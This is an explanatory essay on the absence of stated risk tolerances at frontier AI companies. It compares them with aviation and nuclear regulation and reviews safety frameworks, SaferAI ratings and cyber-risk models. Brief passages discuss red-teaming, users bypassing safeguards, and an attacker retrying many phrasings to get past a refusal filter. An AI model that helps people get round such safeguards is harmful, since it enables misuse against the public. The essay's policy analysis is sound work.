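# The absence of a stated risk tolerance at frontier AI companies

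## What a risk tolerance is, and how nuclear power and aviation set one

SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, has argued since 2024 that the developers of the most capable AI systems do not state how much risk to the public they will accept. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that without a stated limit, risk can keep rising as models improve while safeguards become less adequate. They add that a developer still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it picks, but outsiders cannot tell what that level is.

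Risk here means the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, such as a one in a hundred chance each year of a cyberattack that costs $1 billion. This definition comes from safety engineering. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that general management standards use a looser definition, in which risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives and includes opportunities as well as losses.

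A risk tolerance is the most risk that a regulator or company decides in advance to accept. Campos and colleagues give the example of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Some papers, including *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), call this a risk threshold.

A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a company's published policy on managing catastrophic risks from its models. These frameworks rely heavily on capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. A company might promise tighter security once a model can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon.

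A risk tolerance describes what might happen to people, which depends on how a model is deployed as well as on the capabilities that a capability threshold describes. The same ability is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one whose developer screens every request. Koessler and colleagues consider risk tolerances more principled and capability thresholds easier to check. They recommend using a risk tolerance to help set capability thresholds. Regulators of aircraft and reactors have done something similar for decades.

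### Aviation: one in a billion

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires airliner designers to show that any "catastrophic failure condition" is "extremely improbable". A failure condition is a dangerous state of the aircraft caused by one or more faults, such as the loss of all flight controls. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, and the FAA normally also classifies as catastrophic any condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. In the FAA's compliance guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), "extremely improbable" corresponds to an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. A rate of one in a billion per flight hour is equivalent to one event in about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

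The permitted probability falls as the harm grows:

| Class of failure condition | Effect on people other than the flight crew | Highest average probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | 1 in a billion |

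The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. On that basis, system failures should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard in a design to check it against that total turned out to be onerous, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

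1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values because it considers the safety achieved in service still acceptable. The tenth and the hundred used in the derivation are both rough assumptions. The derivation started from aviation's existing accident rate and did not estimate how many crashes the public would tolerate. The FAA likewise aimed to keep catastrophic accidents from becoming more likely as aircraft acquired more safety-critical systems.

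Because of that division by a hundred, the limit applies to each failure condition in a design. People often misread it as an accident rate. Campos and colleagues, for example, describe it as the FAA's acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, but the FAA states that its values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". If a thousand aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they would log 90 million hours. In that time, a single failure condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.09 times on average, so the designer could reasonably expect never to see it. A hundred such conditions would together cause an average of nine catastrophes.

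Engineers turn the number into hardware and inspection schedules by working out which combinations of faults could cause each catastrophe. They start from the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. So designers add backup systems and keep them separate from the main ones, to stop one fault from disabling both. Engineers must then deal with combinations of failures. Some of the hardest to handle include a fault that nobody notices until something else breaks.

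In one FAA example, a component fails silently at a rate of 4 in a million per hour and is checked every 1,000 hours, which puts the chance that it is already broken at 4 in 1,000. Combined with one other fault, this failure would cause a catastrophe about once in a billion flights of two and a half hours, which is within the main limit on catastrophic failures. The design is still unacceptable because a separate criterion caps the chance of the hidden fault at 1 in 1,000. Checking the component every 250 hours would reduce the chance to that cap, so the risk limits help determine how often mechanics must inspect it.

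The phrase "extremely improbable" is legally binding on the designer, while the one-in-a-billion figure is guidance that the FAA applies with some flexibility. A result up to three times the limit can still count as "on the order of" one in a billion. But a good calculation is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### US nuclear power: a thousandth of other risks

American reactor regulation began without a numerical limit on risk. A 1954 law called for "adequate protection" of public health and safety but didn't define the term, and nobody had a method for quantifying the risk of a reactor accident until 1975. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an advisory committee urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set quantitative safety goals, as Hossein Nourbakhsh recounts in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal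 Policy* (2025). The NRC held workshops with industry, public interest groups and universities, published a proposal for comment in 1982, began trying out a revised version in 1983, and adopted the final policy in 1986.

The policy starts with goals in words. A nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of individuals, and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of generating electricity by competing means. Two numerical objectives give this content:

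- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

If a neighbour's chance of dying in some other accident is 5 in 10,000 a year, the plant may add at most 5 in 10 million, or one-thousandth of that risk. The NRC judged this ratio low enough that people living or working nearby would have no special concern about the plant.

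To check directly whether a plant meets the objectives for neighbours' risk of death, an analyst has to estimate how the fuel would melt, what would escape from the building and how much radiation would reach people outside, with large uncertainties at each stage. The NRC's staff therefore chose two quantities from earlier in the chain of events, which depend mostly on the plant itself. Core damage frequency is the estimated rate of accidents that severely damage the reactor's fuel, and its guideline is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year. Large early release frequency is the estimated rate of major escapes of radioactive material before people nearby have had time to evacuate, and its guideline is 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The staff estimated from existing risk studies that this second value would keep prompt deaths within the 0.1% objective. The owner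 of a plant above either figure can still propose changes to what its licence allows, but the NRC expects those changes to lower the frequency or leave it unchanged.

The NRC's first attempt to find a stand-in for its health objectives failed. The 1986 policy also proposed a limit of 1 in a million per reactor-year on any "large release", but didn't define the term. The staff worked on a definition for years and concluded in 1993 that every candidate would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent. The NRC gave up the attempt. When someone derives a measurable threshold from a tolerance, a round number that sounds about right can be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

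All of these figures are goals. In 1990 the NRC decided that estimates of reactor risk were too uncertain for its numerical objectives to serve as licensing requirements, and it told its staff to use them to judge the regulations as a whole. The objectives also cover only deaths. The NRC considered adding land contamination in 2000 and wider economic damage after the 2011 Fukushima accident, but added neither. The 1986 policy was still unchanged in 2025. However, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026), a licensing rule that the NRC unveiled in March 2026 gives calculated risk a larger role by allowing reactor designers to use risk analyses to determine safety requirements.

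### Britain: two limits and a duty in between

Koessler and colleagues report that the British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000 per plant-year. The unit matters where several plants are close together, because a per-plant limit allows a neighbour's total risk to grow with the number of plants, unlike a limit on each person's annual risk.

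Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". This means adding safety measures until the money, time or trouble required for the next one would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. An operator whose plant poses a risk of 1 in 50,000 therefore can't stop just because that figure is well below the upper limit. If there were only a single fixed limit, a company could reduce risk to that level and do no more. The rule addresses this problem, but applying it takes a good deal of judgement about what counts as reasonable.

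The United States came close to the same structure. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed an upper limit and a lower goal for each type of risk, and a duty to keep risk "as low as reasonably achievable". Under that duty, plants should spend up to $1 million to avert a delayed death from cancer and up to $5 million to avert an early death. The final safety goals contain neither the paired limits nor the spending figures. A similar duty remained in American radiation rules, but in 2026 the NRC proposed to remove it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation ‘as low as is reasonably achievable’*.

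### Limits of the comparison

Public authorities set all of these numbers, and in the American nuclear case it took seven years to get from the first formal recommendation to the final policy. Campos and colleagues think regulators should also set the tolerance for AI, through democratically legitimate processes. They ask companies to state their own only as a stopgap until a regulator does. A company that sets its own limit has a conflict of interest that the FAA and the NRC do not, because it profits from a loose limit.

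Aviation regulators also relied heavily on experience. The British aviation authority could start from a rough accident rate because airliners had been flying for years, and the FAA has since had decades of service records to check the result against. Nuclear power is the closer precedent for AI on this point. When the NRC adopted its goals, it acknowledged a "direct lack of severe accident experience" and used estimates it knew were uncertain. But its analysts largely understood the parts and physics of the reactors they were studying, so their estimates were firmer than estimates of AI risk are.

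The nuclear objectives would also fit some AI harms badly. Much of the concern about advanced AI is about rare events on a very large scale, but the objectives cap the risk to each person, so they treat one accident that kills a thousand people much like a thousand separate deaths at the same odds. The advisory committee had wanted to give extra weight to rare accidents with many early deaths, but the two objectives the NRC adopted do not include that weighting.

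Aviation and nuclear regulators set their numbers mainly with equipment failures in mind, and deliberate harm is harder to quantify. The FAA leaves sabotage and similar intentional acts out of the external events that designers must consider, and it says that quantifying the probability of even an honest mistake by a pilot or mechanic is infeasible at present. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. Yet much of the danger from AI comes from people who would use a model to attack others, and Ziosi and colleagues describe the frameworks for anticipating such misuse as immature. An engineer may multiply the probabilities of two faults only after showing that they are independent, and developers can't assume that independence for safeguards against misuse, because an attacker who gets past one will then try to defeat the next.

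## 2023 to 2024: companies set capability thresholds, and critics ask what they rest on

AI companies began publishing safety frameworks in 2023. The first was the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2023) put into effect that September. Anthropic modelled it loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow when handling dangerous pathogens. The company sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs) and promised stricter safeguards at each higher level. ASL-1 covered models that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed its best model of the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2 and thought the next generation might reach ASL-3. It put off defining ASL-4 until it was about to train an ASL-3 model.

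One way for a model to reach ASL-3 was to show "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability, as defined by 50% aggregate success rate" on a list of tasks in the appendix. The tasks tested basic skills a model would need to gather resources and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to guard such a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) well enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal them and states could do so only at significant expense. Before releasing the model, Anthropic would also add strong protections against misuse and have experts test it intensively.

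Anthropic thus specified an ability and the safeguards to go with it. But the 50% is a test score, and Anthropic did not estimate how likely a model with that score would be to hurt anyone, with or without the safeguards. It did say that the scale of harm it had in mind was thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A model could also reach ASL-3 if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with a baseline of search engines and textbooks. This is a limit on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline, but Anthropic put no number on "substantially". It excluded other companies' language models from the baseline so that it could not use a rival's dangerous model to excuse its own.

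Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It also promised not to release an ASL-3 model until thorough red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model do harm, found "no risk of catastrophe". Taken literally, that is a risk tolerance of zero. But red-teaming can show only that the particular testers didn't find a danger. If an attack works on average once in a hundred tries, testers who try it 300 times still have about a 5% chance of never seeing it succeed.

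OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which graded several categories of risk from "low" to "critical". "Low" meant that a category was not yet a significant problem and "critical" meant the maximum level of concern, according to the passage quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI called the boundaries "risk thresholds", but Koessler and colleagues class them as capability thresholds because OpenAI defined them by what a model can do.

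Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, also used capability thresholds. In 2018, Google had come a little closer to stating a risk tolerance when it said it would pursue applications with a material risk of harm only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Koessler and colleagues consider this a very vague tolerance, since much depends on how Google applies it.

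### Putting a number on Anthropic's thresholds

In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance and tried to estimate how much risk the policy's thresholds would allow. They used a survey of limits in other industries, where the highest tolerated frequency of an accident killing at least 1,000 people ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year.

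Anthropic had suggested that a model might reach ASL-4 when it added as much risk of misuse in a field, such as biological weapons, as existed without AI. The researchers cited work that put the existing risk of a biological catastrophe at around 1 in 100 a year. On that estimate, a model could add almost another 1 in 100 before it reached ASL-4, which is a hundred times the loosest limit in the survey. They proposed that companies instead set the ASL-4 threshold within the survey's range, and the ASL-3 threshold at a hundredth of that figure.

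Those figures apply to a model before anyone adds safeguards. A company could use them to decide when to act, but they don't limit residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are added. The calculation is also fragile, because Anthropic's suggestion for ASL-4 was tentative and the researchers themselves call the baseline highly uncertain. The survey's range covers a factor of a million, so a company could cite a precedent for either a very strict or a very loose figure. Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted a government or industry body to standardise the thresholds eventually.

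### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and METR counts four more that joined later. The companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They could define these thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which a model is used, or other factors. A company could therefore keep the promise by listing capabilities, without estimating risk or stating a risk tolerance.

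Twelve companies had published frameworks by the time Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed them. The commitments left each company to decide what "intolerable" meant. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) points out that no universal standard for acceptable risk existed, so every developer set its own. Definitions of catastrophe varied too. The rubric counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in costs, a threshold its authors admit is somewhat arbitrary. Anthropic had written of "thousands" of deaths.

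### The arguments for and against a stated tolerance

A month after Seoul, Koessler and colleagues examined whether AI companies and regulators should state a tolerance. They compared it with capability thresholds and with compute thresholds, which are limits on the amount of calculation used to train a model:

| Type of limit | Example | Main weakness | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 operations, in the EU's AI Act | Compute is only loosely related to harm | Pick out models that need a closer look |
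| Capability threshold | The model can give instructions for acquiring a biological weapon | Leaves out how many people would misuse the model and how prepared society is | Trigger stronger safeguards or a pause |
| Risk tolerance | At most a 0.01% increase in the risk that an attacker acquires a biological weapon | Estimates of risk are still unreliable | Help to set capability thresholds, and inform decisions directly |

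The researchers argue for a tolerance mainly because it deals directly with harm to the public. A company that looks only at compute or capabilities may spend its effort on harmless models and overlook dangerous ones. If a company expresses its tolerance in common units, such as expected deaths, it can also notice if, for example, it guards against cyberattacks far more strictly than biological attacks. They concede that risk estimates alone would allow this comparison. But a company can ignore an estimate, and a tolerance makes that harder by attaching a consequence to the result.

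Tolerances also appeal to regulators because required safeguards may go out of date quickly, whereas a limit on risk lets companies find the cheapest way to meet it. The regulator would then need a lot of expertise to check their work. A limit fixed in advance also stops a company from deciding what is acceptable after it has seen its results.

Koessler and colleagues consider the difficulty of estimating AI risk the main objection to risk thresholds. There have been few incidents to learn from, and experts have a poor understanding of how the models work and why they fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable. In 2024, companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and left out how likely that was. Omitting likelihood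 can make a capability threshold too loose, but it can also make it too strict, for example if the people who would misuse a model have no access to it.

AI also has so many uses that its developers can't foresee or answer for every consequence. The researchers think a regulator can address this by specifying which harms count, as courts do when they decide liability for an accident. For existing dangers such as cyberattacks, they would usually apply the tolerance only to marginal risk, measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Choosing the baseline is harder. If companies include the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it thinks the others will.

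Setting a risk tolerance means deciding how much a life is worth and how cautious to be when the facts are unclear. Regulators have reached very different answers. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, British authorities treated a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable when dangerous substances are in transit, while Swiss authorities set the limit at 1 in a billion a year for fixed installations and tunnels. The difficulty of choosing is a weak reason not to state a tolerance, because companies already make the same choice, without announcing it, each time they release a model.

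The objection about incentives is more serious. Fixing a limit in advance is meant to stop a company from excusing whatever risk it finds, but it also gives the company a reason to lower its estimate of that risk. Suppose a company announces that it will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model enables a biological attack, and its analysts then estimate the chance at 1 in 1,000. The company can't claim that this was acceptable all along, but it can revisit the estimate. If the analysts multiplied the probabilities of five stages of an attack, halving each one would divide the total by 32, to 1 in 32,000, which is within the limit. Experts might find each of the five changes defensible.

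Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage to a different assessor, bringing in outsiders, or having regulators verify the estimates. An assessor who sees only one stage finds it harder to tell which answer would suit the company, but the company could still choose assessors it knows to be optimistic.

A limit fixed in advance still seems worth having if the company publishes its risk estimate and the reasoning behind it. Critics can then argue that the probability given for a particular stage is too low. Without a limit, the company has less reason to understate the risk, but only because it can accept any figure. A tolerance could do harm if the estimate stays private, since the company could advertise that it had met a numerical safety limit and nobody could check. Companies face a similar temptation with capability thresholds, because they can test their models half-heartedly or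 rewrite the thresholds.

As a compromise, the paper proposes that a risk tolerance should inform decisions without dictating them. Companies would use it to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. They could also compare a risk estimate directly with the tolerance. An estimate above the tolerance might oblige them to run more tests, or to notify the board or a regulator, who might have a veto. As estimates improved, companies would give the tolerance more weight.

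This is a sensible way to treat estimates that may be badly wrong, but it gives companies back much of the discretion that a tolerance is supposed to remove. If a company found that one of its capability thresholds allowed more risk than its tolerance, the compromise would let it keep the threshold because the capability is very useful or because it has good reason to distrust the estimate, and a company under commercial pressure will easily find such a reason.

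### SaferAI's first ratings

SaferAI published its first ratings of AI companies' risk management on 2 October 2024, scoring each company from 0 (non-existent) to 5 (strong). Chow (2024) reported the results for TIME in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. Anthropic scored highest of the six companies, at 2.2, which SaferAI labelled "moderate". SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak", and Meta and Mistral AI "very weak". xAI scored 0 because it had published almost nothing about its risk management.

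SaferAI assessed how the companies identified, analysed and reduced risks, including their red-teaming procedures. It did no red-teaming of its own and left out internal governance. The ratings depended heavily on what a company had made public, as xAI's score illustrates.

The companies scored lowest on risk tolerance. SaferAI wrote in *Towards quantitative AI risk management* that no AI company had stated a quantitative risk tolerance. The low scores partly reflect SaferAI's standard, which treats setting a numerical tolerance as the first step in analysing risk. But Koessler and colleagues, who were more doubtful than SaferAI about relying on numbers, had also found no clear limits at the companies.

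SaferAI illustrates the risk tolerance implicit in a capability threshold with a typical conversation about whether Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are good enough. One person worries about an attack that could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance at about 5% and finds that acceptable, because the risk of inaction seems at least as high. The second person has accepted a very large risk, since a 5% chance of a million deaths is 50,000 deaths on average. If the two agree on what the model can do, further testing would not settle their dispute.

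SaferAI suspects, without offering evidence, that some developers already make such estimates but keep them private because "numbers seem unserious". It answers the objection that the first estimates would be poor by arguing that nuclear engineers' early estimates were also poor and improved after publication opened them to outside criticism.

### Anthropic's October 2024 revision

Two weeks after the ratings came out, Anthropic replaced its policy. Its *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the new version as "more flexible and nuanced". Henry Papadatos of SaferAI objected that Anthropic had exchanged precise thresholds and safeguards for looser descriptions. The new policy replaced the 50% score on the replication tasks with a threshold that a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or if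 it could dramatically speed up AI progress, to roughly a thousandfold increase in effective scaling in one year. The policy also described what safeguards should achieve, whereas the old one had listed specific measures. Papadatos feared that Anthropic would loosen its requirements as its models improved and competition grew.

*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, by another critic, makes the related complaint that employees would now design the tests as they went along and send their findings to the chief executive, who has a strong incentive to release models.

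The criticism is fair for the replication threshold, because outsiders lost a score they could have compared with Anthropic's results. But it overstates how precise the old policy was, because the misuse threshold had always depended on the word "substantially". The new threshold also describes a different and more advanced ability, so Anthropic changed both when its safeguards would apply and how clearly it defined the trigger.

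Anthropic could have defended that change by showing that risk stayed within a stated limit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the original policy as a commitment to "keep risks below acceptable levels", but Anthropic had never given a figure for "acceptable". Outsiders therefore could not tell how much more risk, if any, the company would accept by waiting until a model could replace a junior researcher.

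## Early 2025: SaferAI's method for deriving thresholds from a tolerance

In February 2025, four months after its first ratings, SaferAI published a method for deriving thresholds from a risk tolerance, a step it had criticised companies for leaving out. Campos and colleagues start from the tolerance and work out which safeguards a company needs at each level of model ability to stay within it.

The company first states its tolerance in one of two forms. The preferred form is probability times severity per unit of time, with the template of a less than X% chance of $Y million in damage per year. Where severity is hard to measure, the company may instead describe a harmful scenario in words and limit only its probability. The template is safer than the formula because a limit on the product alone would treat a 1% chance of losing $1 billion and a certain loss of $10 million as equal, since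 both come to $10 million a year.

The company then builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm. One step might be a criminal group using a language model to find weaknesses in a business's software. Experts estimate the probability or size of each step, as nuclear engineers do for the stages of a reactor accident.

Nobody can directly measure the yearly chance of a catastrophe while training a model, so the company translates its tolerance into things it can measure. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable proxy for risk, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable proxy for how well safeguards work, such as the number of conversations per month in which users bypass them. The company sets thresholds in pairs, so that if the model reaches a certain KRI, the safeguards must reach a certain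 KCI. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, needs a specified level of security against theft to keep the risk of large economic damage below 1% a year.

This KRI is a capability threshold, but it is tied to a stated increase in risk. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which hacking tasks a model would have to solve before it raised a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large American company by 10 percentage points. A company that tested its models on those tasks could explain why it set the threshold where it did.

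Finally, the company applies the safeguards and keeps measuring both indicators during training and after release. If it can't reach the required KCI, it must halt development until it can. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023, but without a tolerance for judging whether its safeguards were good enough. Campos and colleagues want companies to do most of this work before the final training run, because strong security takes a long time to build and commercial pressure grows as a release date approaches.

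### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Twenty criminal groups a year each attempt a cyberattack that would cause $1 billion in damage. A new model without safeguards would raise each group's chance of success by 0.5 percentage points. That is 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 extra successful attacks a year on average, or roughly a 10% chance of at least one.

If the company tolerates a 1% chance per year that its model causes such an attack, its safeguards must stop 90% of the added risk. If it tolerates 5%, they need to stop only half. In general:

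share of added risk to stop = 1 − tolerance ÷ (number of groups × added chance of success)

| Tolerance (chance per year) | Model adds 0.5 points per group | Model adds 1 point per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 95% |
| 5% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 0% | 50% |

The KRI stands in for the added chance of success and the KCI for the share of risk stopped. Once a company sets any two of the tolerance, the KRI and the KCI, it can calculate the third from the equation. Suppose the best available safeguards stop 80% of the added risk and the tolerance is 1%. The company can then accept a model that adds at most 0.25 percentage points to each group's chance of success. Campos and colleagues expect that companies will most often need to solve for the KRI in this way, because few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, which leaves the model's capabilities as the main thing to adjust.

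The equation also works in reverse. A company that releases the 0.5-point model with safeguards that stop 80% of the added risk has accepted a 2% chance of an attack each year, even if it has never discussed the figure. SaferAI's main criticism is that publishing a capability threshold and matching safeguards without a stated tolerance leaves no basis for choosing among safeguards that stop 50%, 90% or 95% of the risk.

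However, this relation depends on the risk model. If 40 groups would attempt the attack, the 1% tolerance requires safeguards that stop 95%. A company could therefore meet a strict tolerance with weak safeguards by assuming few attackers.

Choosing a KCI is difficult too, because blocking 90% of harmful requests doesn't stop 90% of the harm. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 20 phrasings of a request would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

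A company also has to divide its tolerance among many dangers. Campos and colleagues compare the tolerance to a budget and say a company might allocate more of it to cyberattack risk if it wanted its model to be especially good at coding. If the 1% in the example had to cover ten equally risky scenarios, each would get 0.1%, and the safeguards against this one attack would have to stop 99% of the added risk.

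### A 10% chance per year

Campos and colleagues give a sample tolerance for critical infrastructure of a 10% yearly chance that a language model helps someone damage it. They use the figure to show the format and do not argue for it. The tolerance is loose. If the chance were 10% every year and the years were independent, the chance of at least one such event in ten years would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Keeping the ten-year chance to 10% would require a yearly limit of about 1%.

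The wording is open to even more interpretation than the number. "Damage" could mean an afternoon's disruption at one water plant or a blackout that lasts for weeks and kills thousands of people. A 10% limit may be reasonable for the disruption, but for the blackout it would be a thousand times looser than the loosest limit in the survey that Anderson-Samways and colleagues used, which was 1 in 10,000 a year for accidents killing at least 1,000 people. It is also unclear whether the limit covers one company's models or every company's.

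### Who should set the number

Campos and colleagues prefer that regulators set the tolerance. One reason to agree is that companies have a conflict of interest. Another is that the paper defines a risk tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, and no company controls that total. If five companies each kept their own risk to 1% a year, and those risks were independent, the chance that at least one of them contributed to a catastrophe in a given year would be about 4.9%. A regulator could start from the total and divide it among the companies, much as the British aviation authority divided its accident rate among a hundred failure conditions.

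Until a regulator sets the tolerance, the paper asks companies to consult the public, seek guidance from regulators where they can, and justify any large departure from the limits in other industries, for example with a cost-benefit analysis. A company could still choose a lenient figure. Regulators might also come to treat the industry's first figures as normal and hesitate to set a much stricter one. But safeguards chosen without a stated tolerance can become normal in the same way, and a published figure is easier to criticize. If one company stated a tolerance of 1% and a competitor stated 10% for the same harm, journalists and legislators could ask the competitor to explain the difference.

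### Attempts to estimate the risk

Campos and colleagues concede that the methods available in early 2025 could not rigorously show that a given KCI keeps risk below a tolerance. SaferAI tested part of the idea in a small pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). Experts estimated how much a model able to solve progressively harder Cybench tasks would help criminals develop and deploy malware. Only seven of the twenty invited experts answered every question.

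A much larger attempt followed in December. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They estimated these quantities first for a world without useful AI, then for one in which attackers had models that could solve particular hacking tasks.

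Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, and revised their answers after a group discussion. Each had to give about 50 estimates per round, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different experts. The results suggested that the AI of late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. But when the researchers tried both methods on the ransomware scenario, some of the human experts' estimates of the increase were more than ten times as large as the simulated ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using the study's exact numbers for decisions.

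They also assumed that attackers could bypass any safeguards, because determined attackers mostly could at the time. Their models therefore connect a KRI to risk but contain no KCI. A company could use them to estimate how dangerous an unprotected model would be, but would have to add another factor to determine whether its protections were sufficient.

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, studied a single danger in more depth and did ask about safeguards. A worm is malicious software that spreads by itself. They estimate that the worst one so far, NotPetya in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage. They argue that the hardest part of building such a worm is an "elite exploit", a way of taking control of widely used software without its user doing anything.

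Their risk model combines how many attackers could build a worm, how many would want to, and how much damage it would do. They also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events, with 17 to 21 respondents in each round. Respondents considered a world in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop elite exploits within three months, using models that anyone can download, with no safeguards. In that world, the median expert put the chance of at least one $10 billion worm attack in 2026 at 41%, about 3.5 times the figure without such AI. The median superforecaster put it at 15%, a threefold increase.

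Within each group, the top of the risk model's 90% range for expected damage is 10 to 100 times the bottom. The estimates also depended on how the researchers asked. Without the AI improvement, the median expert's estimate of the chance of a $10 billion attack implied expected damage of about $2.4 billion a year, while the median expert's estimate for all worms together was about $15 billion. Smaller worms could explain some of the gap, but Halstead and Righetti expect the largest attacks to cause most of the total damage and consider the higher estimate implausible.

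The median respondents in both groups thought keeping models behind a company's own safeguards would reduce the risk, but individual respondents disagreed widely about how much. When the survey ended in January 2026, the median expert expected AI to reach the assumed level of ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. That spring Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was far better at writing exploits, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

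### What the September 2026 workshop left open

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts to explain why such estimates remain weak. Several of its authors work at SaferAI, so many of the admissions of weakness come from people who want the method to succeed.

One problem is that test scores are good evidence that a model has an ability but poor evidence of how often people would use it to do harm. Another is that most risk models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. An attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds about 3% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if they always succeed or fail together. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking experts for the chance that each step succeeds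 given that the previous one did, which is harder to estimate. Modelling every connection would be harder still, since ten inputs have 45 possible pairs.

Most models also describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence, while real attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. There is almost nothing to check the results against, because the AI catastrophes in question have not happened. Insurers, by contrast, can compare a flood model with records of floods. Even comparing with a world without AI is getting harder as more attackers use AI. Participants suggested checking single steps instead, for example with trials that measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers.

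They did not settle who should build the models and who should check them. Some wanted companies to produce a first version and outside evaluators to challenge it with independent information. Jackson and colleagues add that an organisation should not audit a developer to which it has sold services.

### Whether a tolerance helps when estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten

In the invented example, a tenfold error in either direction greatly changes how much risk the safeguards must stop. If the model really adds a 1% chance of an attack, it meets the 1% tolerance with no safeguards. If it adds an average of one attack a year, the safeguards must stop 99% of the risk. An opponent of numerical limits can fairly object that a company could defend almost any decision with estimates this uncertain.

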